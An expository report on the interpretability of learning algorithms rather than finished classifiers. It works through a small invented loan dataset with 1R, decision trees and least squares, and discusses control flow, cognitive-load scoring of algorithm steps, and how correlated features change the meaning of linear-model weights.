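# Can people understand how a classifier was learned? Steps, linearity, branching and stopping in learning algorithms

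## Classifiers, learning algorithms and four conditions for understanding them

A classifier is a rule or function that assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants likely to repay from those likely to default, and hospitals use them to sort tissue samples into benign and malignant. In machine learning, a learning algorithm, or learner, takes past cases whose classes people know and returns a classifier that fits them, so nobody writes the rule by hand.

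Most interpretability research concerns whether people can understand the finished classifier, for example whether a loan officer can see why the rule turned down an applicant. One can also ask whether the loan officer could follow how the learning algorithm got from old loans to this rule rather than another. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) treats learning algorithms separately from the kinds of model they produce. According to the survey, many classic learning algorithms train for accuracy, and the resulting models are interpretable as a by-product, as long as they stay small and simple.

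A feature is a property of a case that the classifier can use, such as income or postcode. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, reserves the word for properties that mean something to a person, so a single pixel of a photograph does not count. A training example is a case together with its known class. A model family is the set of all classifiers that a learner could return, such as all rules that use only one feature. People use "model" for the learner, the classifier and the family alike, but Leblanc uses it only for the family.

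Whether something is understandable depends on who is trying to understand it. Three kinds of user matter for a classifier: the designer who chooses or programs the learner, the domain expert who works with the result (a loan officer, a radiologist), and the person whom the classifier judges. Leblanc thinks that two people can form completely different ideas of how the same classifier works internally. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) proposes a numerical score for how hard an algorithm is to learn, which depends on the user group as well as on the algorithm. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) calls a method transparent if its designer can describe and motivate how it gets parameters from training data and labels from new data. A method could pass that test even if no loan officer or applicant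 understood it. So "interpretable" is best read as "understandable to a named kind of user with reasonable effort".

### Eight loan applicants

The following table is invented and small enough to work through on paper. Each applicant has three yes-or-no features: a steady job (J), savings (S) and an earlier default (D). The class is whether the applicant repaid.

| Applicant | Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Earlier default (D) | Outcome |
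|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | repaid |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | repaid |
| 3 | yes | no | no | repaid |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | not repaid |
| 5 | no | yes | no | not repaid |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | not repaid |
| 7 | no | no | no | not repaid |
| 8 | no | no | yes | not repaid |

One of the simplest learners is the one-rule learner, 1R or OneR. It goes back to Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, whose title gives the main finding. *Decision Rules*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, sets out the procedure. For each feature, count how often each class occurs with each value of the feature. For each value, predict the class that occurs most often. Add up the errors these predictions make on the training examples, and keep the feature with the fewest. Numerical features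 need a preliminary step that cuts them into intervals, but the loan table has none. The counts come out like this:

| Feature and value | Repaid | Not repaid | Prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J = yes | 3 | 1 | repaid | 1 |
| J = no | 0 | 4 | not repaid | 0 |
| S = yes | 2 | 2 | tie | 2 |
| S = no | 1 | 3 | not repaid | 1 |
| D = yes | 1 | 3 | not repaid | 1 |
| D = no | 2 | 2 | tie | 2 |

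The rule based on a steady job makes one error in total, and the rules based on savings and an earlier default make three each. So the learner returns the rule "steady job means repaid, no steady job means not repaid". The two ties don't change these totals, since either prediction would make two errors. A tie between the best features would matter more. In that case, according to *Decision Rules*, 1R takes either the first of them or the one that does better on a chi-squared test, a standard statistical test of association.

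The one error is on applicant 4, who has a steady job but no savings and an earlier default. 1R cannot fix it without making another error, because no classifier in its model family gets all eight applicants right. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant and so 2⁸ = 256 classifiers. 1R's family contains only the eight that use at most one feature: "yes means repaid" and "yes means not repaid" for each of the three features, plus the two rules that give everyone the same answer. A linear model, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, can sort all eight applicants correctly. For example, with yes as 1 and no as 0, the rule "repaid if 2J + S − D is at least 2" does so.

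### Three levels of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three levels at which a machine-learning system can be transparent.

Simulatability is a property of the whole classifier. It holds when a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time, as anyone can with "steady job means repaid". Lipton argues that no model family is automatically simulatable, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

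A classifier is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. In the weighted sum above, the weight of −1 on an earlier default is easy to interpret. Lipton warns that such interpretations are fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

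Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, which gives some confidence about retraining it later. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for the deep learning methods of 2016, and added that humans are not transparent at any of the three levels.

The last of these is knowledge of what can be proved mathematically about the learner. A loan officer could accept on authority that training has a unique solution without knowing how the computer reaches it. A person can also follow a procedure line by line without knowing whether it would reach the same answer if the bank ran it again. Following a learner's steps is therefore different from knowing its guarantees, and Lipton's scheme has no separate category for following the steps.

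### Where learner and classifier come apart

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) lists the interpretability of the algorithm separately from the interpretability of the model. This distinction is useful because an understandable algorithm can produce either an understandable or an opaque model, and so can an opaque algorithm.

With 1R on the loan table, both the learner and the classifier are understandable, and an applicant could check both with a pencil. Suppose the table also has a postcode feature with 20,000 values. 1R still counts, takes majorities and adds up errors as before, but if it chooses postcode, the classifier has 20,000 lines. It may well choose postcode. *Decision Rules* points out that features with many values fit the training data too easily, and that a feature with a different value for every example makes no errors on that data.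 A loan officer could look up any one line of this classifier, but could not survey the whole or say what the bank is basing its decisions on. Lipton allows for such a case by suggesting that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one concerning the size of a model and the other the work needed for a single prediction.

Bayesian Rule Lists, a learner that *Decision Rules* also describes, can give the opposite result. It draws a first list of rules at random, from a probability distribution that favours short lists, and then repeatedly adds, switches and removes rules to find a list that is probable given the data. On the loan table it might return this list: if steady job and savings, repaid; otherwise, if steady job and no earlier default, repaid; otherwise not repaid. Any applicant can apply the list in seconds, but few loan officers could explain why a random search produced it.

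In a deep neural network, both the classifier and the learning process are usually opaque. The classifier is a calculation with a great many parameters. Roscher and colleagues note that training can end in any of several local minima (settings that no small change would improve), so even the designer cannot easily get the same solution twice.

A finished rule also shows little about how well it fitted the training examples. If applicant 4 had repaid, 1R would have returned the same classifier, but with no errors instead of one in eight. Someone who followed the learner would know the error count, which can't be worked out from the rule alone. Leblanc makes the same point with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of data that look different on a graph but give almost the same regression line. This leaves open whether a user needs to know how well a rule fitted.

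### Four conditions

What would it take for a user to follow a learner? Four conditions suggest themselves.

1. The steps are understandable. A step is one operation of the learner, at the level of detail at which somebody explains it to the user.
2. The steps have a linear order. They run in a fixed sequence, each once, with no branching and no open-ended repetition.
3. The branching is understandable. Where a test decides what the learner does next, the user understands the test and can see why it came out as it did.
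4. The stopping is understandable. Where the learner repeats something until a test ends the repetition, the user understands that test and why the learner should return its result at that moment.

The four conditions give a learner two ways to pass: it can have understandable steps in a linear order, or understandable steps with understandable branching and stopping. A learner with a linear order has no branches or open-ended loops, so the conditions on branching and stopping don't apply to it. They matter for learners whose steps don't run in a linear order, which include most of those in use. "Linear" here describes how the learner runs, not whether the classifier it returns is a linear model.

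1R passes, or nearly passes, in the first way. The number of features is fixed before the learner starts, so we can write out the "for each feature" loop as a list: count for J, count for S, count for D, compare. The comparison is a borderline case, because a programmer would see tests and branches in "take the smallest of three numbers", while a loan officer would see a single step. The learner also continues in the same way whichever feature has the smallest count. Whether a procedure counts as linear can therefore depend on the level of detail in its description.

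These four conditions are a way of organising the question, not an established doctrine. The nearest precedent is *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), which defines an "interpretable step" as a simple update to a model and an "interpretable path" as a chain of such updates from a base model to a more complex one. A step might change one coefficient of a linear model or split one leaf of a decision tree into two. But these paths represent how a person comes to understand a model piece by piece, and the learning algorithm may have produced the same model through different steps.

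### The structured program theorem

The case for using only four conditions comes from the theory of programming. Early programs were full of jumps, instructions that sent the computer to another line, and arrows in their flowcharts could run from any box to any other. Boehm and Jacopini (1966), in *Flow Diagrams, Turing Machines, and Languages with only Two Formation Rules*, proved that every program with jumps can be transformed into an equivalent one without them. Three ways of combining instructions are enough: sequence (do this, then that), selection (if a test holds do this, otherwise that) and repetition (do this as long as a test holds). Programmers call this the structured program theorem.

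Leroy (2024), in *The birth of control structures*, gives a short proof of a well-known variant. The proof works by numbering the boxes of the flowchart from 1 upwards, using 0 for the end, and adding a variable that holds the number of the box to run next. A single loop runs that box, sets the variable to the number of the box that should follow, and repeats until the variable is 0. The resulting program does the same thing as the flowchart. Leroy points out that people often credit this one-loop version to Böhm and Jacopini, although it appeared in a letter by D. C. Cooper in 1967. Böhm and Jacopini's 1966 paper proves something different by rewriting the diagram piece by piece, and the resulting program may need several loops. Either version is sufficient for this report.

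Learning algorithms are programs, so the theorem applies to them. Lalor and Guo use it to argue that sequence, selection and repetition are enough to represent any algorithm, from a regression to a neural network. A learning algorithm's control flow (the order in which its operations run) consists only of these three structures. The questions about steps and their order concern sequence, the question about branching concerns selection, and the question about stopping concerns repetition.

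Sequential covering, a family of rule learners in *Decision Rules*, uses sequence, selection and repetition. The learner starts with an empty list. It learns one rule that picks out some of the repaid loans, adds the rule to the list, removes the applicants it covers, and repeats these steps on the remaining applicants. On the loan table, the first rule might be "steady job and savings", which removes applicants 1 and 2. The next might be "steady job and no earlier default", which removes applicant 3. No repaid loans are left, so the learner stops and classifies everyone else as "not repaid". Adding a rule and then removing applicants is sequence. The search for each rule involves selection, since the learner compares candidate conditions and pursues the better one. Repeating these steps is repetition, and the stopping condition is that no repaid loans are left.

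Still, the theorem guarantees only that the questions are complete, not that they are easier to answer. Barendregt (2020), in *Gems of Corrado Böhm*, reports Donald Knuth's objection that removing jumps mechanically can produce a program with no recognisable relation to the original. This is clearest in the one-loop version, where every learner has one loop and one stopping condition, "the variable is 0". A user can understand that condition perfectly and learn nothing about why training ended. So the four conditions have to apply to the description the user gets, and a bad description of a learner can fail them even if a good one would pass.

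Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter against the jump instruction, which Leroy reproduces, helps explain why a linear order is attractive. Dijkstra thought that people are good at grasping static relations and poor at picturing processes that unfold in time. In a plain sequence, the reader can mark how far the process has got by pointing to a place on the page. Inside a loop, the reader also needs to know which round it is, and Leroy adds that after a branch the reader needs to remember how the earlier tests came out.

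### What control flow leaves out

A user might understand every step, branch and stopping condition of a learning algorithm and still be puzzled by the classifier, because the data, the choice of features and the settings come from outside the algorithm.

The data for a loan table can only come from people who received a loan, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. An applicant would not discover this by following 1R's counting. People also chose the table's features. They decided to record "savings" as yes or no, set the threshold between the two, and left out whatever else the bank knew.

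*Decision Rules* has a good example of what this can do, in which 1R learns to predict the sex of penguins from body measurements, each divided into five intervals. 1R picked bill depth, and its rule predicts female, male, female, male, male from the shallowest bills to the deepest. Anyone can check the counts behind the rule. In the shallowest interval, for example, 13 of 15 birds were female. Yet the zigzag makes no obvious biological sense. *Decision Rules* cautions that the model lumps all the species together, which probably causes the zigzag. A zoologist could follow this learner completely but would still have to examine the choice of features to find the problem.

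The number of intervals, five, is a setting, and so is 1R's way of breaking ties. Settings matter more in larger learners. Roscher and colleagues observe that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, is easy to write down. They find its learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and batch size (how many examples go into each update) less clear, and designers tend to choose both by rule of thumb.

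## What makes a single step understandable

A loan officer can understand a learner's step in one respect but not another. The officer may know which operation the learner performs and be able to repeat it, know how the operation helps find a good classifier, or know what the result means in lending.

The French computer scientist Gilles Dowek illustrates the difference between an operation and the reason for its result with the multiplication 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check this, but the working doesn't show why every digit is a 4. The reason is that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111, and 36 is 4 × 9. *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d’apprentissage machine ?* (Pégny and Ibnouhsein, 2018) takes the example from a French ethics report, which uses it to distinguish a proof from an explanation.

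### Counting, averaging, multiplying and inverting

1R counts the outcomes for the four people with steady jobs and predicts "repaid", since three of them repaid. It chooses the more common class because that makes the fewest errors on these four. The result means that most people with a steady job paid the bank back. A designer, a loan officer and an applicant can all fully understand this step.

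Averaging is almost as familiar. Suppose a learner describes each class by its average member, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The three applicants who repaid have savings values of 1, 1 and 0, which average to 2/3. No applicant has that value, but it is easy to read as "two out of three had savings". It is harder to understand why the learner should use 2/3 instead of the majority value, 1. The average has the smallest sum of squared differences from the data, while the majority value has the fewest mismatches. Someone familiar with averages may have no opinion on whether squared differences are the right thing to minimise.

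Some learners multiply probabilities to compare candidate rules. In the loan table, three-quarters of the applicants with a steady job repaid and none of the others did. If those were the true rates, the probability of all eight outcomes would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or about 0.105. The same calculation for savings gives about 0.007, so the learner ranks the job rule higher. The operation is school arithmetic, but the reason for it depends on the assumption that borrowers default independently of one another. A loan officer who remembers a factory closing that led to several defaults might well object. The meaning of the result is also easy to get wrong. The 0.105 is the probability of getting exactly these eight outcomes if the rates are correct, not the probability that the job rule is correct. With a thousand loans, it would usually be tiny even for the best rule.

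Learning algorithms that fit linear models often invert a matrix, here a square table of numbers. Multiplying by the inverse undoes multiplication by the original matrix. The purpose of this step is to separate the overlapping contributions of the features. Few loan officers could perform the inversion or explain its purpose. A designer can do both, but may still be unable to say what a particular number in the inverse means in terms of loans.

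### How big is a step?

Taking an average is one step for somebody who knows what an average is, but somebody who doesn't needs at least two steps, adding up the numbers and then dividing by how many there are. Lalor and Guo base their score for an algorithm's difficulty on this observation.

They start from the algorithm's control flow graph, a flowchart of its blocks of instructions, and redraw it for a particular group of users using cognitive load theory, which psychologists use to design teaching. According to this theory, working memory can hold only a few things at a time (the classic estimate is seven, plus or minus two), while long-term memory is practically unlimited. Long-term memory stores knowledge in organised units called schemas, and each schema takes up only one place in working memory, however elaborate it is.

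The theory also distinguishes three kinds of mental load by their source. Extraneous load comes from bad teaching, and germane load is the effort that learning requires. Intrinsic load depends on the material and on what the learner already knows. Lalor and Guo measure only intrinsic load.

To redraw the diagram, they break the algorithm down into its most basic operations. Wherever several boxes together make up something for which the users have a schema, a single box replaces them. Loops over a whole list disappear, because people think of "all the items" and don't go round a loop in their heads. Conditions remain as "contexts", drawn as rectangles around the operations that they restrict. The score of algorithm *a* for user group *u* is then a sum over all the operations *n* in the new diagram:

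CC(*a*, *u*) = Σ e^CL(*n*), where CL(*n*) = C(*n*) + P(*n*) + 1

Here C(*n*) is the number of conditions that apply to the operation, P(*n*) is the number of earlier operations that feed directly into it, and the 1 stands for the operation itself. The constant e is about 2.718. The exponential reflects the assumption that each extra thing to keep in mind adds more difficulty than the last, though Lalor and Guo allow for other curves.

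Their example is calculating a shop's revenue from a list of prices and a list of quantities sold. Some readers know only addition and multiplication, while others also know the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results.

| Task | Score with addition and multiplication | Score with the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | e + e² ≈ 10.1 | e ≈ 2.7 |
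| Revenue from items above $10 | e² + e³ ≈ 27.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| Revenue from items above $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ ≈ 74.7 | e³ ≈ 20.1 |

In the middle row, a reader without the dot product has to keep two things in mind while multiplying (the multiplication and the price condition) and three while adding (the addition, the multiplication that feeds into it and the price condition). The score is therefore e² + e³. Each new condition multiplies the score by e for both kinds of reader.

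Lalor and Guo also score two methods of recommending films. One predicts a rating by adding the overall average rating, the film's average difference from it, and the viewer's average difference from it. This method scores 172 both for readers with school mathematics and for readers with university mathematics, because it requires only school mathematics. The other predicts a viewer's rating from those of similar viewers. It scores 360 for readers with school mathematics and 259 for readers with university mathematics, who can treat operations on whole lists of ratings as single steps.

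Oddly, a simple count can score as harder than inverting a matrix. Counting the applicants who have a steady job and repaid is one operation with two conditions, so it scores e³, or about 20, unless the reader already treats such a tally as one step. For a designer who has a schema for it, inverting a matrix is one operation with no conditions, so it scores 2.7. That may be a fair measure of how hard the operation is for the designer. But the score doesn't measure how hard it is to understand a step's reason or meaning, and both are much easier to understand for the count.

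### Tests with readers

Lalor and Guo derived their scores from theory and ran no user study. They see this as an advantage, because studies are expensive and can show that one algorithm is harder than another without explaining why. They prove that every algorithm has exactly one score for each user group, that a computer can calculate it, and that it never rises when a group learns more schemas. These proofs concern only the formula, and nobody has shown that readers find the second revenue task nearly three times as hard as the first, that difficulty grows exponentially, or that a loop over a whole list adds no difficulty for a reader.

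Recent experiments with programmers provide evidence about some of these assumptions. Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025), in *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, gave 56 students, researchers and professional developers four exercises on the software of a supermarket chain. In one exercise, the program calculated each supplier's mean delivery time. Half of the participants saw comments that named the algorithms and linked to Wikipedia. Their median score was 32.25 out of 40.5, compared with 26.25 for the others, and both groups took about the same time.

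The comments helped people with medium programming experience most, by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.1 points for the least experienced and 2.3 for the most experienced. This fits the idea of schemas quite well, since a name should help most when people know the algorithm but don't recognise it in the code. However, Neumüller and colleagues made this comparison only after the experiment, and they suggest that the exercises may have overwhelmed the beginners. Overall, programming experience accounted for 56% of the variation in scores and the comments for less than 3%.

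The assumption that loops add no difficulty looks weaker. Da Costa and da Costa (2026), in *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, tracked the eye movements of 32 students reading short programs. Some programs used a "for" loop, which goes through a list automatically. Others did the same kind of calculation with a "while" loop, where the programmer has to set up a counter and advance it. Lalor and Guo's score would be the same for both, because their diagram doesn't include the counter. But the students spent 95% longer on the "while" loops and looked back more than twice as often, especially at the lines that managed the counter.

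With so few students, neither difference was statistically significant. The clearest result was for list comprehensions, which put a loop, a condition and the result on one line. Students took 55% longer over programs that used them, and this difference held up under a stricter test. Lalor and Guo could reply that an awkwardly written loop adds extraneous load, which they don't try to measure. But then a bank can't use the score to predict how hard applicants will find its own description of a learner.

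A proper test of the score would measure effort step by step. Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025) show a possible method in *NRevisit*. They divided four Java programs into regions along their loops and conditions, and recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 35 programmers. The number of times a programmer returned to a region correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.99) with the effort visible in the brain recordings. Hao and colleagues object to scores calculated from the code alone because these assume a typical programmer. Lalor and Guo's user groups answer only part of this objection, since people with the same schemas can still differ in how tired or distracted they are.

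Effort is also different from understanding. The software company SonarSource's "cognitive complexity" score for code matches reading times and readers' own ratings better than correct answers, according to research summarised in *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026). Reading times are themselves an unreliable standard. In one data set discussed in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025), they range from 3 to 1,649 seconds.

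People can also understand the result of an operation they couldn't carry out themselves. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds that one of 25 algorithms had sorted, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. People did well even when a large language model had done the sorting, as long as it followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would. They did badly with some simple word counts, because the idea behind the count didn't occur to them. The experiment tested predictions, not knowledge of steps, but it suggests that a loan officer might understand the result of a learner's step that no officer could carry out, such as having a language model mark which applications mention illness, better than the inverse of a matrix.

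### Steps from one classifier to the next

Besides looking at each step on its own, one can look at the classifier it produces. *The Price of Interpretability* offers a formal way to do this. Each model *m* has a cost *c*(*m*), such as its number of errors on the training examples. The step neighbourhood S(*m*) is the set of models that are one interpretable step away from *m*, such as one more split in a decision tree. An interpretable path of length *K* starts from a very simple base model *m*₀, such as a tree with no splits, and continues through a sequence of models *m*₁, …, *m*_K, each in the step neighbourhood of the one before.

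Whoever applies the framework chooses S. The only formal requirement is that S(*m*) is never empty, so it is an assumption of the framework that the chosen steps are understandable.

The simplest measure of a path is its length, but this misses something. *The Price of Interpretability* compares two decision trees for 50 irises of two species, based on the length and width of their petals. Both trees have three splits and get two flowers wrong. One starts with a split that already separates the species well. The other starts with a poor split, which later ones have to repair. To tell them apart, the proposed measure adds up the costs of all the models along the path:

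L = γ*c*(*m*₁) + γ²*c*(*m*₂) + … + γ^K *c*(*m*_K)

The loss of a model is the lowest value of L on any path that leads to it, and a lower loss means a more interpretable model. γ determines which steps count most. If γ is very large, the models with the fewest steps have the lowest loss. If it is close to zero, the first steps count most. With γ = 1, the better iris tree has a loss of 9. Its final version makes two errors, so the two trees before it must make the other seven.

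The loan table shows the same thing on a smaller scale. One tree splits first on steady job, which leaves one error. It then splits the people with a steady job by savings, which still leaves one error, and splits those without savings by earlier default, which leaves none. With γ = 1, the loss is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A tree that starts with savings needs four splits to classify everyone correctly. Its best path has 3, 1, 1 and 0 errors, a loss of 5, although both trees give every applicant the same answer.

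The reason for a step can also be hard to see. The split on savings doesn't remove any errors, and its purpose becomes clear only with the next split. *The Price of Interpretability* has a similar example, in which four steps update a linear model of test scores at Californian schools and the reader has to look ahead to see why the first is there. That step adds the average income of the district and leaves the error at 0.122. The second corrects the existing weight for subsidised lunches, and the error falls to 0.117. After two more steps it is 0.097.

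The steps a learner took to build the finished model may differ from the steps a reader takes to understand it. They match when the learner adds one piece at a time and never takes anything back. A simple tree learner that always adds the best available split works this way, as do sequential covering and some regression methods that change one weight at a time.

The reader's route differs from the learner's if the learner later prunes the tree, because the reader never sees the removed branches. The routes also differ if the learner calculates all the weights at once, as least squares does, or searches at random, as Bayesian Rule Lists does. The computer did not take the four steps in the school example either, because the method behind them optimises the whole path together. A path that the learner did not take may still satisfy an applicant who wants to understand the bank's rule, but an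 applicant who suspects that the bank tried out rules until it found a convenient one needs to know what the learner did.

### Office decisions and learned rules

Public offices had to explain long procedures well before machine learning. Pégny and Ibnouhsein think that offices can explain them because ordinary administrative decisions break down into smaller decisions (compositionality), and the smallest of these are simple enough for anyone to understand (elementarity).

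Together, these properties allow an office to explain a decision by giving only the relevant part of the procedure. If it refuses somebody a benefit, it can say that the benefit is only for couples with more than two children. It can skip the rules for other kinds of applicant and the conditions that this applicant met. Points systems, such as the one that Paris uses to allocate social housing, also have both properties. But if a bank refused a loan because the square of the client's age times the client's weight was above some limit, the decision would still break down into parts, but the parts would make no sense to the client. Pégny and Ibnouhsein think deep neural networks can lack both properties.

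The two properties have so far been about deciding a case, but they also hold when 1R learns a rule. Its choice of the job rule breaks down into simple counts, error totals and a comparison. However, the choice can't be explained by extract. An office can ignore the rules that never came into play, but 1R uses every applicant in the total for every feature. No single applicant decided the choice either, because the job rule would still win if you removed any one of the eight. The loan officer can give a short answer, that this rule made one error and the other two made three each, but that answer summarises the whole table.

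A decision tree is a little better in this respect. Once the learner has split the applicants by whether they have a steady job, the next split among those who do depends only on applicants 1 to 4. The officer can explain that split without mentioning the other four.

Pégny and Ibnouhsein consider a model's training well defined, and designers can trace it through the code. But nobody can guarantee that the training data represent the problem. When nothing extracted from the classifier explains an error, people have to go back to the training. In 2015, for example, Google's image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas, and the company could correct this only by removing images of gorillas and other primates from the training data.

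Pégny and Ibnouhsein compare this to explaining an absurd official decision by describing the politics behind the regulation. Such an explanation shows where the error came from, but doesn't justify the decision or help anyone contest it. Their comparison seems too pessimistic for a learner as simple as 1R. An applicant who sees the counts could object that eight loans are too few, or that the bank recorded someone's savings wrongly, and the bank could redo the count.

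## Linear procedures, and why some of them stay opaque

1R is easy to follow partly because its steps come one after another: count, add up, compare. Least squares, a standard way of fitting a linear model, also has steps that run in sequence, and its instructions fit into one short formula. Yet many applicants who could check 1R with a pencil would not understand that formula. A linear order spares the user any trouble with branching and stopping, but a procedure can still be hard to understand for other reasons.

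### Three meanings of "linear"

The word "linear" has three meanings in this field, and people have taken each of them as a sign of simplicity.

In a linear procedure, with its fixed order of steps, readers can easily keep their place, which was Dijkstra's point.

A linear model compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, attribute its appeal to the limits of human thinking. A sum with few terms suits people's limited working memory. People are also poor at judging how three or more variables are related, and the weights let them compare the influence of different features. Many medical scoring systems use whole-number weights to make this comparison easier.

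In the 1980s, Arbab and Michie were interested in linear decision trees, in which each question leads to at most one further question and every other answer leads straight to a class. One of the trees for the loan table is linear. It first tests for a steady job and predicts "not repaid" if there is none. If there is one, it tests for savings and predicts "repaid" if there are some. If there are no savings, it tests for an earlier default. The tree that starts with savings isn't linear, because both answers lead to a question about the job. A reader can go through a linear tree from top to bottom like a checklist, without setting a second branch aside for later.

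1R's rule for the loan table is linear in three senses: a linear procedure produced it, it is a linear tree with one question, and it is a weighted sum with a single weight. These properties usually don't occur together. For example, the perceptron, an early learner, returns a linear model after an open-ended series of corrections, and a learner that grows a linear tree has to choose its questions as it goes.

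A linear procedure can also be extremely long, because a programmer can write out any loop of known length as a list, as with 1R's loop over the features. With eight million applicants, "for each applicant, add 1 if there is a steady job" becomes eight million lines, and the procedure is still linear. Nobody would read them all. People understand such a list through the loop behind it ("do the same for everyone"), as Lalor and Guo assumed. In a linear procedure, the user always knows what the learner will do next, but there may be far too many steps to read.

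### Least squares on the loan table

Least squares gives each applicant a score, which is an intercept (a fixed starting amount) plus a weight for each feature the applicant has. With "repaid" coded as 1 and "not repaid" as 0, it picks the intercept and weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between scores and outcomes.

For the loan table, this takes hardly any algebra. Every combination of features occurs exactly once, so the four people with a steady job have the same mixture of savings and earlier defaults as the four without. The comparison between the two groups is fair as it stands, and the weight of each feature is simply the difference between two averages:

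- steady job: 3/4 − 0/4 = 0.75
- savings: 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25
- earlier default: 1/4 − 2/4 = −0.25

The average score must equal the average outcome, which is 3/8. Half of the applicants have each feature, so the features contribute (0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 3/8 on average, and the intercept is therefore 0.

| Applicant | Calculation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 + 0.25 | 1 | repaid |
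| 2 | 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 | 0.75 | repaid |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | repaid |
| 4 | 0.75 − 0.25 | 0.5 | not repaid |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | not repaid |
| 6 | 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 | not repaid |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | not repaid |
| 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 | not repaid |

The rule "repaid if the score is above 0.5" classifies all eight applicants correctly, which no rule in 1R's family can do. Applicant 4's score is exactly 0.5, though, and a computer that rounds during the calculation might get 0.5000001 and accept the loan. A threshold of 0.6 would be safer. The score can't be read as the probability that somebody will repay, because applicant 8 has a score of −0.25 and probabilities can't be negative.

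The shortcut with averages works only for balanced tables like this one. The general formula for the weights is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is the table of features written as 0s and 1s, with an extra column of 1s for the intercept. Xᵀ is the same table turned on its side, y is the list of outcomes, and ⁻¹ stands for the inverse. With yes-or-no features, the two products are nothing but counts. XᵀX contains the number of applicants who have each pair of features, and Xᵀy the number with each feature who repaid:

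| | All | J | S | D | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| J | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A loan officer could fill in this table by hand, but the inverse is harder to follow. Its row for savings is −0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, so the officer has to take half of the repaid loans to people with savings and subtract a quarter of all repaid loans: 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25. This is the earlier difference, 2/4 − 1/4, rearranged. Few officers would recognise it, and most wouldn't be able to follow the inverse step.

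The procedure as a whole is still linear. It makes the counts, inverts a matrix of known size and multiplies, in that order whatever the data. The exception is a table in which one feature exactly duplicates another (or a combination of others), because the matrix then has no inverse and the formula gives no result.

### The same procedure with correlated features

Suppose another branch of the bank also has eight old loans, and records only jobs and savings.

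| Steady job | Savings | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | 3 | 0 |

Each feature on its own looks the same as before. Three of the four people with a steady job repaid, and none of the others did. Two of the four people with savings repaid, compared with one of the four without. Only one number has changed in the table of counts for jobs and savings. Three people have both, up from two, so the two features are now correlated.

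Least squares follows the same steps and returns a weight of 5/6 for a steady job, −1/6 for savings, which was positive before, and an intercept of 1/24. An officer who reads the weights as before would conclude that savings make people less likely to repay, although savers at this branch repaid twice as often as non-savers.

The inverse causes this. In terms of the two simple differences, the weight for savings is now 4/3 × 0.25 − 2/3 × 0.75 = −1/6. The subtraction removes the advantage that savers have because most of them also have steady jobs, leaving a comparison of savers with non-savers who have the same job status. Among people with a steady job, 2/3 of the savers and all of the non-savers repaid, a difference of −1/3. Nobody without a steady job repaid, so the difference in that group is 0. The average of these two differences is −1/6.

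So the weight does have a meaning, but a different one from the one it had in the balanced table. The "all of the non-savers" above is only one person, and if that person had defaulted, the weight for savings would have been +1/3. Neither the formula nor the finished classifier shows any of this. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts everyone with a steady job and rejects everyone else, so the weight for savings doesn't affect any decision.

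*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, says that people can intuitively grasp each feature's contribution from its coefficient if they keep the other features constant, and it recommends special techniques for correlated features. On paper, a user can easily keep savings constant while changing the job, but at the second branch only two of the eight applicants have one without the other. Ustun and Rudin report that many linear models have coefficients whose signs conflict with experts' views because features are correlated, and that some researchers therefore force the learner to return the signs that experts expect. This makes the classifier easier to accept but the learner no easier to follow, because the user also has to understand why a weight that would have been negative is missing.

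### Too many steps, and results in between that mean nothing

Inverting a matrix with n rows takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. For the loan table, with three features and an intercept, that is about 64, which a person could do by hand in an afternoon. With 999 features and an intercept, it is about a billion. A person could understand each of those multiplications, but doing one every second would take almost 32 years.

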